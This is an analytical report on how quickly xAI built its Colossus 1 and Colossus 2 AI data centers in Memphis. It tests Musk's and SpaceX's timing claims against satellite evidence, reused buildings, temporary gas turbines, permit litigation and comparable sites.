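Musk's post was about Colossus 2 alone, but even adding Colossus 1 doesn't bring the January total to a gigawatt unless the second cluster at Colossus 2 was also running. Colossus 1's 340 MW of IT power raises the two sites to 579 MW, or 753 to 811 MW of facility power. The second cluster would raise facility power to between 1,079 and 1,162 MW, but it would have had to start within four days of an image in which Epoch AI saw no sign of it. Even in June, SpaceX needed both sites to reach a gigawatt. Its prospectus of June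 3 states that they "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power".

Installed generation is harder to test because there is no precise figure for January. SemiAnalysis counted about 460 MW of turbines in operation or under construction in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-May 2026, the site had about 1.3 GW, according to Cleanview, which tracks power for data centers. Generation could have been anywhere between those figures when Musk posted. Even a gigawatt of turbines would not amount to a gigawatt training cluster, because some turbines may be in reserve or installed before the chips they will power.

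The gigawatt figure best fits the cluster's planned size. SpaceX's prospectus defines "gigawatt-scale" as infrastructure "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, a definition that a half-built site can meet. SpaceX uses the term in this sense when it describes itself as the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster. Musk made a stronger claim in his January post. He described the cluster as operational and 1.5 GW as the next upgrade, so a reader would naturally conclude that the first gigawatt was already in place.

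The claim was therefore 79 to 149 days early, measured by facility power. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power between the images of April 6 and June 15, in line with Epoch AI's forecast of May. The chip-based estimate of IT power was still slightly below 1 GW in June, and the cooling equipment visible then suggested about 850 MW, 10 percent less. Musk may still have been right about the ranking, because in January Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW before Amazon's and OpenAI's sites.

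None of this contradicts the 91-day and 64-day figures. SpaceX attaches them to clusters of 210 and 220 MW, which is consistent with the cooling equipment in the images. The cluster at the end of the 91 days had about a quarter of the IT power that the site reached in June, so it would be wrong to conclude that xAI built a gigawatt in 91 days.

### Useful work and acceptance tests

A cluster can have every chip running and still do much less work than its size suggests. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into the calculations of the model itself:

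MFU = useful model operations per second ÷ peak operations per second

The Information cites a person who saw an internal xAI memo putting the company's MFU at around 11 percent over recent weeks, when it had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent. At 40 percent, about 137,500 of the same chips would do as much work as 500,000 at 11 percent.

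The figure is low partly because chips lose time waiting for data from one another and researchers leave some idle between experiments while they study the results, so it does not mean that 89 percent of the chips were switched off. It is also consistent with the 95 percent throughput that NVIDIA reported for Colossus 1, which describes the network, not the processors. H100-equivalents measure peak performance, however, so a large cluster with a low MFU can contribute less to training than a smaller one with a higher MFU.

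Buyers of public supercomputers usually require a machine to pass an acceptance test before they take it over. The machine has to run agreed programs correctly, reach agreed speeds and remain stable for a set period. General use can begin long after installation. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois installed the last of the Aurora supercomputer's 10,624 server blades in June 2023. In May 2024, Aurora exceeded a billion billion calculations per second on a standard benchmark, using about 87 percent of the machine. Argonne opened it to researchers around the world in January 2025, 19 months after the last blade was installed.

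Aurora was finished in 2023 by the loosest meaning of "online" and in 2025 by the strictest. It was an unusually difficult project with new types of processor, so xAI should not have needed anything like 19 months to make standard Nvidia hardware work. xAI also had no outside buyer to satisfy, so it could start training on part of the cluster and fix faults as they appeared. This is a sensible way to get early use out of expensive chips, but it means no test report exists to show outsiders what worked on day 122.

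A contract with a customer is the nearest commercial equivalent. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI had counted up to 230,000 GPUs from earlier reports. A company that pays for capacity has a strong reason to check that it works, so the agreement is good evidence for the size of Colossus 1 in 2026. But it came 20 months after September 2024, so it doesn't show how many chips were running then.

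## Existing buildings, earlier orders and the two-year benchmark

xAI installed the clusters it opened after 122 and 91 days in large existing buildings. Other work was done off-site, some of it before the day counts began. Yet SpaceX compares both figures with the time it takes to build a data center on bare land.

### The Electrolux factory

Colossus 1 occupies a factory in southwest Memphis where Electrolux made home appliances until June 2022. Phoenix Investors' *Building is immediately available for lease* (2023), the new owner's announcement, describes 785,000 square feet of air-conditioned space on 217 acres, beside a rail freight terminal and near an interstate. The building, which dated from 2013, had 61 loading docks, ceilings up to 40 feet high, sprinklers, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. The announcement was an advertisement, but a prospective tenant could check all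 of these details on a visit.

The industrial park also had water, gas and transmission lines. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, needed only $1.7 million of improvements to a nearby transmission line to serve a 150 MW customer, according to its *xAi Project Quick Facts*. On a remote undeveloped site, a utility might have to build miles of new line.

The factory's existing electrical connection could at first supply only about 5 percent of the power that 100,000 chips needed, and about a third after MLGW added circuit breakers to the old substation. A new substation to supply the rest was due in 2025, according to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a presentation for residents.

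xAI had to turn an open factory floor into computer rooms. Lockwood, a supercomputer specialist, describes four halls of 25,000 GPUs each. Every hall needed a complete fit-out, and the site needed a cooling plant many times larger than an appliance factory would use. R&D World adds that xAI brought in large Tesla batteries, called Megapacks, to absorb surges in power demand.

xAI thus inherited a structure and a good location, but very little of the equipment that makes a building a data center. Some descriptions omit the inheritance. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, call the first cluster "erected from scratch in 122 days", which is roughly true of the equipment but not of the building.

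### The warehouse at Colossus 2

SpaceX's prospectus qualifies the 122-day figure for Colossus 1 with the words "repurposing the shell of an existing factory", but it adds no similar qualification to the 91-day figure for Colossus 2. A reader could easily conclude that xAI built the second site from scratch.

The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* describes an empty warehouse of about a million square feet on Tulane Road, where contractors were cutting down a row of pines in late February 2025. xAI had been interested in the warehouse for months by then. Its affiliate bought several parcels there for almost $80 million in March, according to property records that Lockwood quotes. The 91 days began in June or July at the earliest, so xAI had owned the building for more than two months before it started counting.

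| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Factory, 785,000 square feet | Warehouse, about 1 million square feet |
| Grid electricity | 8 MW at once, 50 MW by August 2024 | Large substation next to the site, but no final request from xAI when MLGW reported in 2025 |
| Gas | 16-inch main | Small domestic line |
| Water | 20-inch main with 2 million gallons a day to spare | 8-inch main |
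| Nearby power plant | Gas plant in the same industrial park | 802 MW gas plant next door |

The Colossus 2 warehouse gave xAI more floor space than the factory, but according to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), it had a weaker gas supply and was not using the large substation beside it. For electricity, xAI turned to another old industrial site. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that xAI was building its Mississippi power plant on 114 acres that already held a defunct one. Reusing that site also created work, because crews had to remove the old equipment.

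### How much time a ready building saves

The obvious estimate of the time xAI saved by using an existing building is the time it takes to build a shell, which Lovely puts at 18 to 24 months in most American markets. That is an upper limit for xAI, because companies in a hurry build faster than the market as a whole.

Another way to estimate the time needed to reach a finished roof is to subtract 150 days, or about five months, from the length of the whole project. Epoch AI allows that long by default between a finished roof and opening. SpaceX's two-year benchmark then leaves 19 months, which agrees with Lovely. But Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis figure of around 15 months for large training clusters by companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, which leaves only about ten months.

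xAI's own pace may be faster still. Oladimeji (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility*, reported on March 4, 2026 that the company had filed for a permit to put up a new building of 312,000 square feet on Tulane Road. This is probably the third building at Colossus 2, whose roof Epoch AI saw half finished on June 15 and which it expects to be complete on February 25, 2027. Counting back 150 days from February puts the finished roof in late September 2026, 208 days after the report of the permit. Half a roof after 103 days is consistent with that.

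| Basis of the estimate | Time to a finished roof |
|---|---|
| Typical American market | 18 to 24 months |
| SpaceX's two-year benchmark, less 150 days | About 19 months |
| Other companies' large clusters, less 150 days | About 10 months |
| New building at Colossus 2 | About 7 months |

The seven-month estimate is the most relevant to xAI, but it is based on one building with 40 percent of the Electrolux factory's floor area. Epoch AI's completion date is also a projection and may depend on the same 150-day assumption.

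A ready building saves less than the time its shell would have taken, because crews can do other work while the walls go up. At Colossus 1, 131 days passed between the first visible work and Musk's announcement. The first 70 were preparation, and the other 61 followed the inferred arrival of the first rack. On bare land, xAI could have used the time before the roof was finished to upgrade the substation, order cooling equipment and bring in generators. It could not have installed pipes and power distribution in halls that did not exist. With a 208-day shell, the two extremes are:

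all preparation overlaps with the shell: 208 + 61 = 269 days

no preparation overlaps with the shell: 208 + 131 = 339 days

Reusing the factory therefore saved xAI between 138 and 208 days, or about four and a half to seven months. If a new shell had taken ten months, the saving would have been roughly eight to ten months. Both ranges are longer than the 122-day build, so reusing a building contributed more to the record than faster work inside it could have.

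Using the existing factory let xAI run the full cluster sooner only because it also used mobile generators instead of waiting for the substation. On grid power alone, xAI could have run about a third of its chips in August 2024 and would have waited until 2025 for the rest. By then, it could also have finished a new building at the seven-month pace.

### Orders and factory work before the count

Some of the slowest work on a data center, such as ordering chips and raising money, happens away from the site. Nvidia had allocated the chips for Colossus 2 before xAI raised the money to pay for them. xAI has not published the dates of its orders for Colossus 1, but the first racks seem to have arrived only 61 days into the 122-day count, so it probably placed some of the orders before the count began. Fundraising had also begun before then. According to Quartz, xAI announced a $6 billion funding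 round in May 2024, the same month the count appears to have started.

Large transformers usually take two to four years to arrive, but MLGW was supplying 142 MW from the new substation in 2025, no more than 21 months after xAI chose the site. MLGW or xAI probably found transformers in stock, took over another buyer's place in the queue, or used smaller units with a shorter wait. Any of these would have saved xAI time, though in the first two cases somebody had ordered the equipment before the project existed.

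Server manufacturers can also install the servers in each rack, connect its internal cables and coolant lines, and test everything at the factory. On arrival, the racks need only power, coolant and a network connection. This helps explain how xAI could go from the first rack to a training run in 19 days, since a count that starts when a rack arrives excludes the time spent making it.

Factory assembly can shorten a project or merely move work outside the period being counted. Suppose that preparing a hall takes 30 days, assembling the racks takes 40 and installing them takes 20. If technicians assemble the racks in the hall once it is ready, the project takes 90 days. If a factory assembles them while crews prepare the hall, installation can begin after 40 days and the project takes 60, a saving of 30 days.

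Now suppose the factory starts 10 days before the crews do, and the company counts from the first work on the site. The racks arrive on day 30, just as the hall is ready, and the count ends on day 50. But 60 days have still passed since work on the racks began:

lead time = time before the count + days counted = 10 + 50 = 60 days

Moving the start of the count has made the build look 10 days shorter without delivering the cluster any sooner.

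A cluster's build time should not include the full waiting time of every earlier order. A company that buys chips continuously can send them to whichever site is ready first, so an order placed two years ago for general stock is weak evidence of how long one cluster took. Earlier orders matter most to someone trying to copy the build. A company that starts today with no chips, no transformers and no place in the queue should not expect to finish in 122 days, even if it finds an identical factory.

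### The 18 to 24 months and the two-year benchmark

Suppliers reportedly quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for the job xAI then did itself. Quartz reports that in May 2024 xAI was considering building its supercomputer with Oracle. A supplier's quote normally runs from order to delivery, so it is better compared with the 155 to 185 days from xAI's choice of site to the September announcement than with the 122 days. The quoted time is still three to almost five times as long.

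How much of that difference reflects faster work depends on what the suppliers assumed. If they included a new building, the shell alone could account for all of the quoted time, since Lovely also gives 18 to 24 months for a shell. Suppliers also have reasons to quote cautiously that a company building for itself does not, such as penalties for late delivery.

The origin of SpaceX's own benchmark, two years for a 100 MW greenfield site, is also unclear. SpaceX cites no source in the passage where it makes the comparison, and its sources of market data include 41 industry reports as well as its own estimates. Two years is plausible for construction, but too short for a typical project that begins with a request for grid power, because the average wait for a connection is four years.

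xAI put both clusters in existing buildings, which makes the comparison with the two-year benchmark too favorable to xAI. But both clusters were also larger than 100 MW, with estimated IT power of 139 MW at Colossus 1 and 239 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2. xAI therefore did more work than the benchmark covers, which biases the comparison against it.

SpaceX disclosed the reused factory from the beginning. Its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated March 30, and *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated May 7, describe the shell in the same words as the public filing of June 3. Between the March and May drafts, SpaceX dropped the claim that 91 days was eight times faster than the two-year benchmark, and instead gave the two years as an "illustrative comparison" with no multiple.

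SpaceX also softened a claim about cost in the same passage. The March draft put construction costs at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, against a benchmark of $12.3 million. From May, SpaceX wrote only that its costs were "considerably lower". The company may have found both ratios hard to defend, although ordinary editing could also explain the changes.

The eight-fold ratio shrinks quickly when the two sides cover the same work:

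| Basis for the first cluster at Colossus 2 | xAI's time | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's count | 91 days | Two years | 8 |
| From the first visible work | 192 to 233 days | Two years | 3.1 to 3.8 |
| With a new shell added | 299 to 441 days | Two years | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| With a new shell added | 299 to 441 days | 15 months | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The last two rows use the 208-day shell. Their lower figure of 299 days assumes that all the work before SpaceX's count could have overlapped with building the shell, and their upper figure assumes that none could. On this estimate, xAI would have built on bare land in about half the two-year benchmark. It might have had no advantage over the other companies that SemiAnalysis had in mind, or might have finished in two thirds of their time.

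A 2025 report on AI by the investment firm BOND made a looser comparison, between the 122 days and the time it takes to build a house. A house builder usually starts with an empty lot and has to lay foundations, raise the frame and put on a roof. xAI started with a building that already had all three, so rewiring and replumbing an existing house would be a closer comparison.

Data center builders also have a stronger financial reason to hurry than house builders. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the computing hardware in Colossus 1 would cost around $4 billion. If it loses its value over five years, each idle day wastes about $2 million. Avoiding that loss can justify paying many extra electricians, whereas a few weeks' delay to a house costs too little to justify crews working around the clock. Comparing Colossus 1 with a house makes 122 days sound impressive but doesn't show how quickly data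 centers are normally built.

### Finding a building as part of the work

A builder could fairly object to these deductions. xAI wanted 100,000 working chips as soon as possible and had no reason to care who had built the factory. Choosing a site where the slowest step is already complete is a good way to shorten a project, so on this view, subtracting the time the factory saved penalizes xAI for a good decision.

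Any rival could have made the same decision first. Phoenix Investors advertised the factory nationally on December 27, 2023, and xAI was reportedly discussing its plans with Memphis officials by March, according to Government Technology's *What city will be home to the supercomputer behind Elon Musk’s xAI?* Phoenix had bought another former Electrolux factory, in Minnesota, two months earlier, and owned more than 75 million square feet of property.

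The price of the property was not much of an obstacle either. At the $2.7 million per megawatt in SpaceX's first draft, the first two clusters at Colossus 2 cost about $1.2 billion to build, excluding chips. xAI paid $80 million for the property, which equals about 7 percent of that amount.

Competitors treated the speed as real. Gardizy, in *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals*, describes a secret flight over the Memphis factory to photograph it, and reports that xAI's progress pushed OpenAI and others to plan larger data centers. These companies knew how much time an empty factory could save, and they were still alarmed. xAI has also repeated the method, so its first building was not just a lucky find. Converge Digest reports that after the factory and the Tulane Road warehouse, xAI bought an 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven to retrofit.

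This is a convincing defense of xAI's lead time. A company that needed computing capacity in 2024 would have cared about the five or six months from choosing a site to announcing a cluster, and that figure can fairly include the time saved by reusing a building. The argument is less convincing as a defense of comparing xAI's time with that of a greenfield data center, because a competitor that leased a factory would also have avoided most of the two years.

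The method also depends on a supply of large empty buildings close to gas, water and transmission lines. An executive at Phoenix Investors said of the Memphis factory that "nothing else in the country compares to it". That was a sales pitch, but few other buildings are likely to have had the same combination of size and location. Even xAI needs a new shell for its third building at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI projects that the building will be complete almost a year after its permit was reported.

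## Temporary power and what remained unfinished

When Musk announced Colossus 1 in September 2024, the grid could supply at most about a third of the electricity that 100,000 chips needed, and mobile generators had to make up the difference. xAI has since replaced most of those generators and the original cooling plant. Colossus 2 still relies on mobile turbines for nearly all its power.

### The power supply at Colossus 1

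MLGW distributes electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Any customer asking for 5 MW or more must pay for a study of how the new load would affect the grid (MLGW, 2025). xAI wanted 150 MW, which also required a vote by TVA's board, an upgraded transmission line and a new substation.

xAI started without them. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, the first mobile generators arrived in June 2024. MLGW planned to raise the old substation from 8 to 50 MW by August 1 at a cost of $760,000, as WREG, a Memphis television station, reported. Data Center Dynamics wrote that taxpayers would bear this cost, but MLGW says that xAI was paying for all the upgrades.

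TVA's board approved the 150 MW on November 7, 2024, 66 days after Musk's announcement. In July, local opponents had argued that TVA lacked the infrastructure and power to serve xAI while keeping the supply reliable for everyone else (Memphis Coalition, 2024). Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive, said the authority had an obligation to serve but could set conditions. He said xAI had promised to install large batteries and be able to reduce its demand within 30 minutes of a request (Louisville Public Media, 2024). xAI must therefore sometimes give up even its permanent supply, so its batteries and generators remain useful.

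In January 2025, after the approval, Fortune (2025) reported that the first facility still wasn't fully online and that temporary generators were running while MLGW arranged the new substation. This conflicts with Semafor's report that all 100,000 chips had run together in September, unless "fully online" referred to the power supply.

An Epoch AI image from March 6, 2025 shows the new substation almost connected. By May 5, MLGW was supplying the full 150 MW. By then xAI had doubled the cluster and requested another 150 MW, which needed a third substation (MLGW counts it as the second new one).

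| Date | Days since first visible work | Power supply |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 38 to 67 | The first mobile generators arrive |
| July 22, 2024 | 89 | 8 MW from the grid, about 35 MW from generators |
| August 1, 2024 | 99 | Planned date for 50 MW from the old substation |
| November 7, 2024 | 197 | TVA approves 150 MW |
| March 6, 2025 | 316 | The second substation is almost connected |
| May 5, 2025 | 376 | 150 MW from the grid: 8 MW from the old substation, 142 MW from the new one |
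| October 19, 2025 | 543 | Construction continues at the third substation |
| February 11, 2026 | 658 | The third substation is connected, for a total of about 300 MW |

At the peak, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, although xAI's permit covered only 15. Cleanview counted 12 left in May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. xAI still needs some of them to run every chip at full power, because the site's 340 MW of IT power corresponds to 442 to 476 MW of facility power and the grid supplies only 300 MW.

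### Why a count to permanent power is so much longer

The third substation was connected 658 days after the first visible work, five times as long as the 131 days to Musk's announcement. Much of this difference comes from comparing clusters of different sizes. The announcement concerned 100,000 H100s, while the site had the equivalent of 276,000 by February 2026.

The first 150 MW is a fairer match for the original cluster, since Patel estimated that 100,000 chips would need about 155 MW. That supply arrived between the March image and MLGW's May update, 316 to 376 days after work began. Permanent power for the first cluster therefore took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as the cluster itself. The other 282 to 342 days reflect the site's growth, since adding chips postpones the date when the permanent supply is complete, even if each connection arrives on time.

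The remaining gap exists because the generators let the first training run start without waiting for the grid connection, which still took about a year.

Permanent power arrived quickly by American standards. Counting from March 2024, when xAI chose the site, MLGW delivered the first 150 MW in 340 to 430 days and the full 300 MW in at most 712 days, compared with an average wait of four years. Colossus 1 was therefore still clearly faster even when its build time is measured to the arrival of permanent power, though much of that advantage came from the factory's location.

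### The Southaven turbines

xAI did not wait for a grid connection to power Colossus 2. On July 22, 2025, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the Tulane Road building and was not powering the supercomputer. Scientific American explains that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. That is probably true, but xAI had also not started the slow part of the process. By May 2025, discussions had covered anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but MLGW was still waiting for a final request and would not begin its study without one.

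Instead, xAI put gas turbines on the site of the old power plant in Southaven and ran cables across the state line. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, quotes an employee who described this as "copying and pasting" the strategy from Colossus 1 (Pallone (2026) made the remark part of a letter to Musk). The number of turbines grew with the cluster:

| Date | Turbines | Generating capacity |
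|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 27 | At least 495 MW |
| April 2026 | 46, by the state regulator's count | Not given |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 59, counted in satellite images | About 1.3 GW |

Most of these machines sit on trailers, and some are semi-permanent. The word "mobile" can give the wrong impression of their size. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against xAI describe turbines that are 100 feet long and weigh more than 200,000 pounds.

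The permanent plant will use different machines. On March 10, 2026, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines for the site, as Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported. Using the sizes that Cleanview lists, their capacity is:

17 × 16.5 MW + 16 × 35 MW + 8 × 50 MW ≈ 1,240 MW

In mid-May, xAI had not installed any of them. When they arrive, they will roughly match the 1,230 to 1,324 MW of facility power that the site needed in June 2026. They will fall short in early 2027, when Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power, which corresponds to about 2.0 to 2.1 GW of facility power. xAI has also ordered five much larger turbines with a total capacity of 1.9 GW. As at Colossus 1, the date when permanent power can supply the whole site will move as the site grows.

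On July 31, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* (Campbell, 2026) reported that SpaceX expected to take about a year to remove all the temporary turbines from the site. A year from that date is 883 days after land clearing began at Colossus 2. The first cluster came online 192 to 233 days after clearing began, so on this schedule the temporary supply will remain for almost two years after the cluster's launch.

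### Did the mobile turbines need permits?

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a major stationary source of pollution, and the permit requires the best available pollution controls. The rules treat mobile sources differently. The dispute in Southaven is over whether a turbine on a trailer is stationary or mobile.

In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that its turbines would be exempt. The regulator considered them mobile because each was on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI argues that it was entitled to rely on this answer. It also warns that the sudden loss of power from a shutdown would largely stop its chatbot, Grok, from functioning, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

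The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. In its complaint, NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI installed and began operating 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits. Its lawyers argue that a turbine on a trailer is not mobile if it cannot move itself and stays in one place to run a power plant. They estimate that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the state regulator's position also conflicted with federal guidance.

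The federal government nevertheless sided with xAI. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, with support from a Pentagon declaration. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency backed the request in July. In October, xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on Grok for targeting, according to its brief, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

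Judge Debra Brown has ruled against both the government and xAI. On October 19, she let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. Four days later, the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection. On October 30, she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports her finding that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted.

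That ruling removes xAI's main defense, at least in this court, but it does not decide whether the company broke the law or what it would owe. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) makes the same distinction.

The company has so far kept its separate permit for the permanent turbines. Opponents appealed that permit partly because the state did not require xAI to offset its emissions with reductions elsewhere, even though the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld its decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10. SpaceX also faces up to $6.1 million in fines for alleged water permit violations at its Southaven sites, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

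### Cooling and backup systems

xAI also replaced the cooling at Colossus 1 after the site had opened. By September 17, 2025, it had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW during this work. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed every chiller.

Epoch AI's estimate returns to full capacity on November 7, when it expected the third substation to be in use. If the reduction lasted from September 17 until then, the site lost about a quarter of its computing capacity for 51 days, equal to about 12 days of work by all its chips. If it lasted until the February image, the loss was equal to about 36 days of work by all the chips. Both figures assume that the missing chillers forced chips to stop, which the images cannot confirm.

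Backup systems are harder to see. Data centers normally have more generators, chillers and power feeds than they need, so that one can fail without stopping the servers. SpaceX reportedly ran some of its AI facilities for months without backup cooling or redundant power to open them sooner. *xAI’s Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* (The Information) describes reliability problems with xAI's temporary power and cooling that could raise its costs over time.

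Both sites had some backup equipment. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* describes 150 MW of backup batteries at Colossus 1 in 2025, and Colossus 2 had batteries connected before its first cluster came online. But batteries run down, so they cannot replace a failed power plant for long.

The generating capacity in Southaven gives a rough idea of the reserve. At the end of 2025, xAI had at least 495 MW of turbines for a cluster that needed 311 to 335 MW, so it could have lost several turbines without stopping the chips. By June 2026, the site needed 1,230 to 1,324 MW. If the turbines still provided about 1.3 GW, as they had in mid-May, running every chip at full power would have left almost no spare capacity. xAI seems to have used its reserve to power new chips.

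AI training is also hard on turbines. Thousands of chips calculate together and then wait for data together, so their electricity demand can rise and fall faster than a turbine can adjust without strain. Fortune (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts about the damage this causes. One of them said that gas turbines at the Memphis site had developed cracks, and that xAI had installed batteries to smooth out the swings. This unnamed expert is the only source for the cracks, but the mechanism is well understood, and others in the industry described similar damage to gas engines.

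Other companies have had trouble too. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Abilene site went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. At a smaller off-grid data center in Virginia, the turbines failed for 24 hours and the operator had to use diesel generators. The unreliability at Memphis may therefore be due as much to on-site generation as to xAI's haste.

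How disruptive an outage is depends on what the cluster is doing. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so it can resume from the last saved copy after a power failure. People using a chatbot and companies renting the chips notice the failure immediately. Missing backup systems therefore matter more now that xAI sells capacity to Anthropic than they did when it was mainly training its own models.

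### Starting before the site is finished

A chip does the same calculations whether a rented turbine or the grid powers it. If all 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 ran from the September announcement, temporary power kept about two thirds of them working for the 185 to 245 days before the new substation was supplying the site. That equals at least four months of work by the whole cluster. At Colossus 2, nearly all computation so far has depended on the turbines. A forecast of computing capacity on a given date should therefore include a cluster from the day it starts useful work, whatever powers it.

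A low construction cost on opening day is also a poor guide to the final cost if the company then has to buy a second power plant to replace the first. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, on top of $925 million of turbine orders that run until 2029. That is more than the roughly $1.2 billion it cost to build the first two clusters at Colossus 2, excluding chips. SpaceX can use the turbines at other sites or sell them, so the whole purchase should not be charged to Colossus 2.

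The possible fines may not have changed the decision. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each turbine as one violation, the fines for 27 turbines could reach $3.4 million a day. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the hardware in the first cluster at Colossus 2 cost about $6.3 billion, and it loses about $3.5 million in value a day if that cost is spread evenly over five years. Even the maximum penalty on that basis would cost xAI no more than leaving the chips idle while it waited for a permit.

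An order to switch off the turbines would be much more expensive. The NAACP asked for one in May 2026, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Memphis sites and can cancel on 90 days' notice. Colossus 2 has no grid supply, so a forecast that includes its capacity should allow for some chance that a court takes part of it offline before xAI installs the permanent turbines.

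## Comparing builds on the same basis

Readers can tell whether xAI builds faster than its competitors, or built its second site faster than its first, only if they measure every site's build time in the same way.

### A procedure

A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Choose one start event for all sites. The first visible work on the land is the most practical, because satellites photograph it whether or not the company announces it.
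2. Choose one end event, such as the first operation of chips at the site.
3. Choose a capacity in a stated unit, and count the days each site took to reach it.
4. Record what each builder inherited and what temporary power it used.
5. Give a range of dates, from the last evidence that the event had not happened to the first evidence that it had.
6. Keep unfinished sites in the comparison and enter them as "at least this long".

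Leaving out unfinished sites would make construction look faster than it is, because slow projects are the most likely to be unfinished. But a completed site is not slow just because it is smaller than the chosen capacity. Colossus 1, for example, stopped growing at 340 MW of IT power, so it has no build time for 600 MW.

### Epoch AI's three milestones

Epoch AI records three dates for each large site. The first is the start of construction, which it dates to when land clearing or building work first appears in satellite images or local permits. The second is first operation, dated to the first sign that part of the site is running. The third is when the whole campus reaches 1 GW of facility power, even if the company plans more buildings.

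The start of a build is usually the easiest point to date, because low-resolution satellites pass about every three days and can show land being cleared unless clouds hide it. Images sharp enough to show cooling units are much rarer, and Epoch AI has only three of Microsoft's site near Atlanta and five of Stargate Abilene. The recorded date for reaching 1 GW can be late, because a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time a new permit or image shows it has passed 1 GW.

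First operation is often the weakest date, because it may rest only on the default of 150 days after a finished roof. Epoch AI's own records suggest that this is often too short:

| Building | Roof complete | Estimated operation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Building 11 | May 10, 2025 | December 23, 2025 | 227 |
| Stargate Abilene, Building 4 | By September 26, 2025 | May 23, 2026 | At least 239 |
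| Fairwater Atlanta, Building 4 | October 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026 | June 14, 2026 | 121 to 243 |
| Meta Prometheus, Building 18 | By October 14, 2025 | Not by August 31, 2026 | At least 321 |

The operation dates are also estimates, but Epoch AI had more evidence for them than the age of the roof, such as the equipment outside or a company statement. Applying the default to a rival's site can therefore make the rival look two or three months faster than it was.

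The date of first operation is uncertain for one of xAI's closest competitors, New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings were operating by June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. The first confirmation came on October 17, when the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running there. The site therefore took between 500 and 616 days to reach first operation, and only the upper figure is supported by direct evidence.

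In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. Most of the end dates were forecasts. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) described roughly the same range as the time from construction to operation, which is a different endpoint. For example, Abilene's first building was operating more than a year before the campus reached 1 GW.

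Three sites have now passed 1 GW of facility power on Epoch AI's later figures:

| Site | Days from first visible work to 1 GW | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 402 to 472 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| New Carlisle | 731 to 773 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Stargate Abilene | 832 to 884 | 2.3 to 2.4 |

The headline finding in an Epoch AI newsletter (2025) was that gigawatt build times "can be 2 years or less". So far, only Colossus 2 is clearly under two years.

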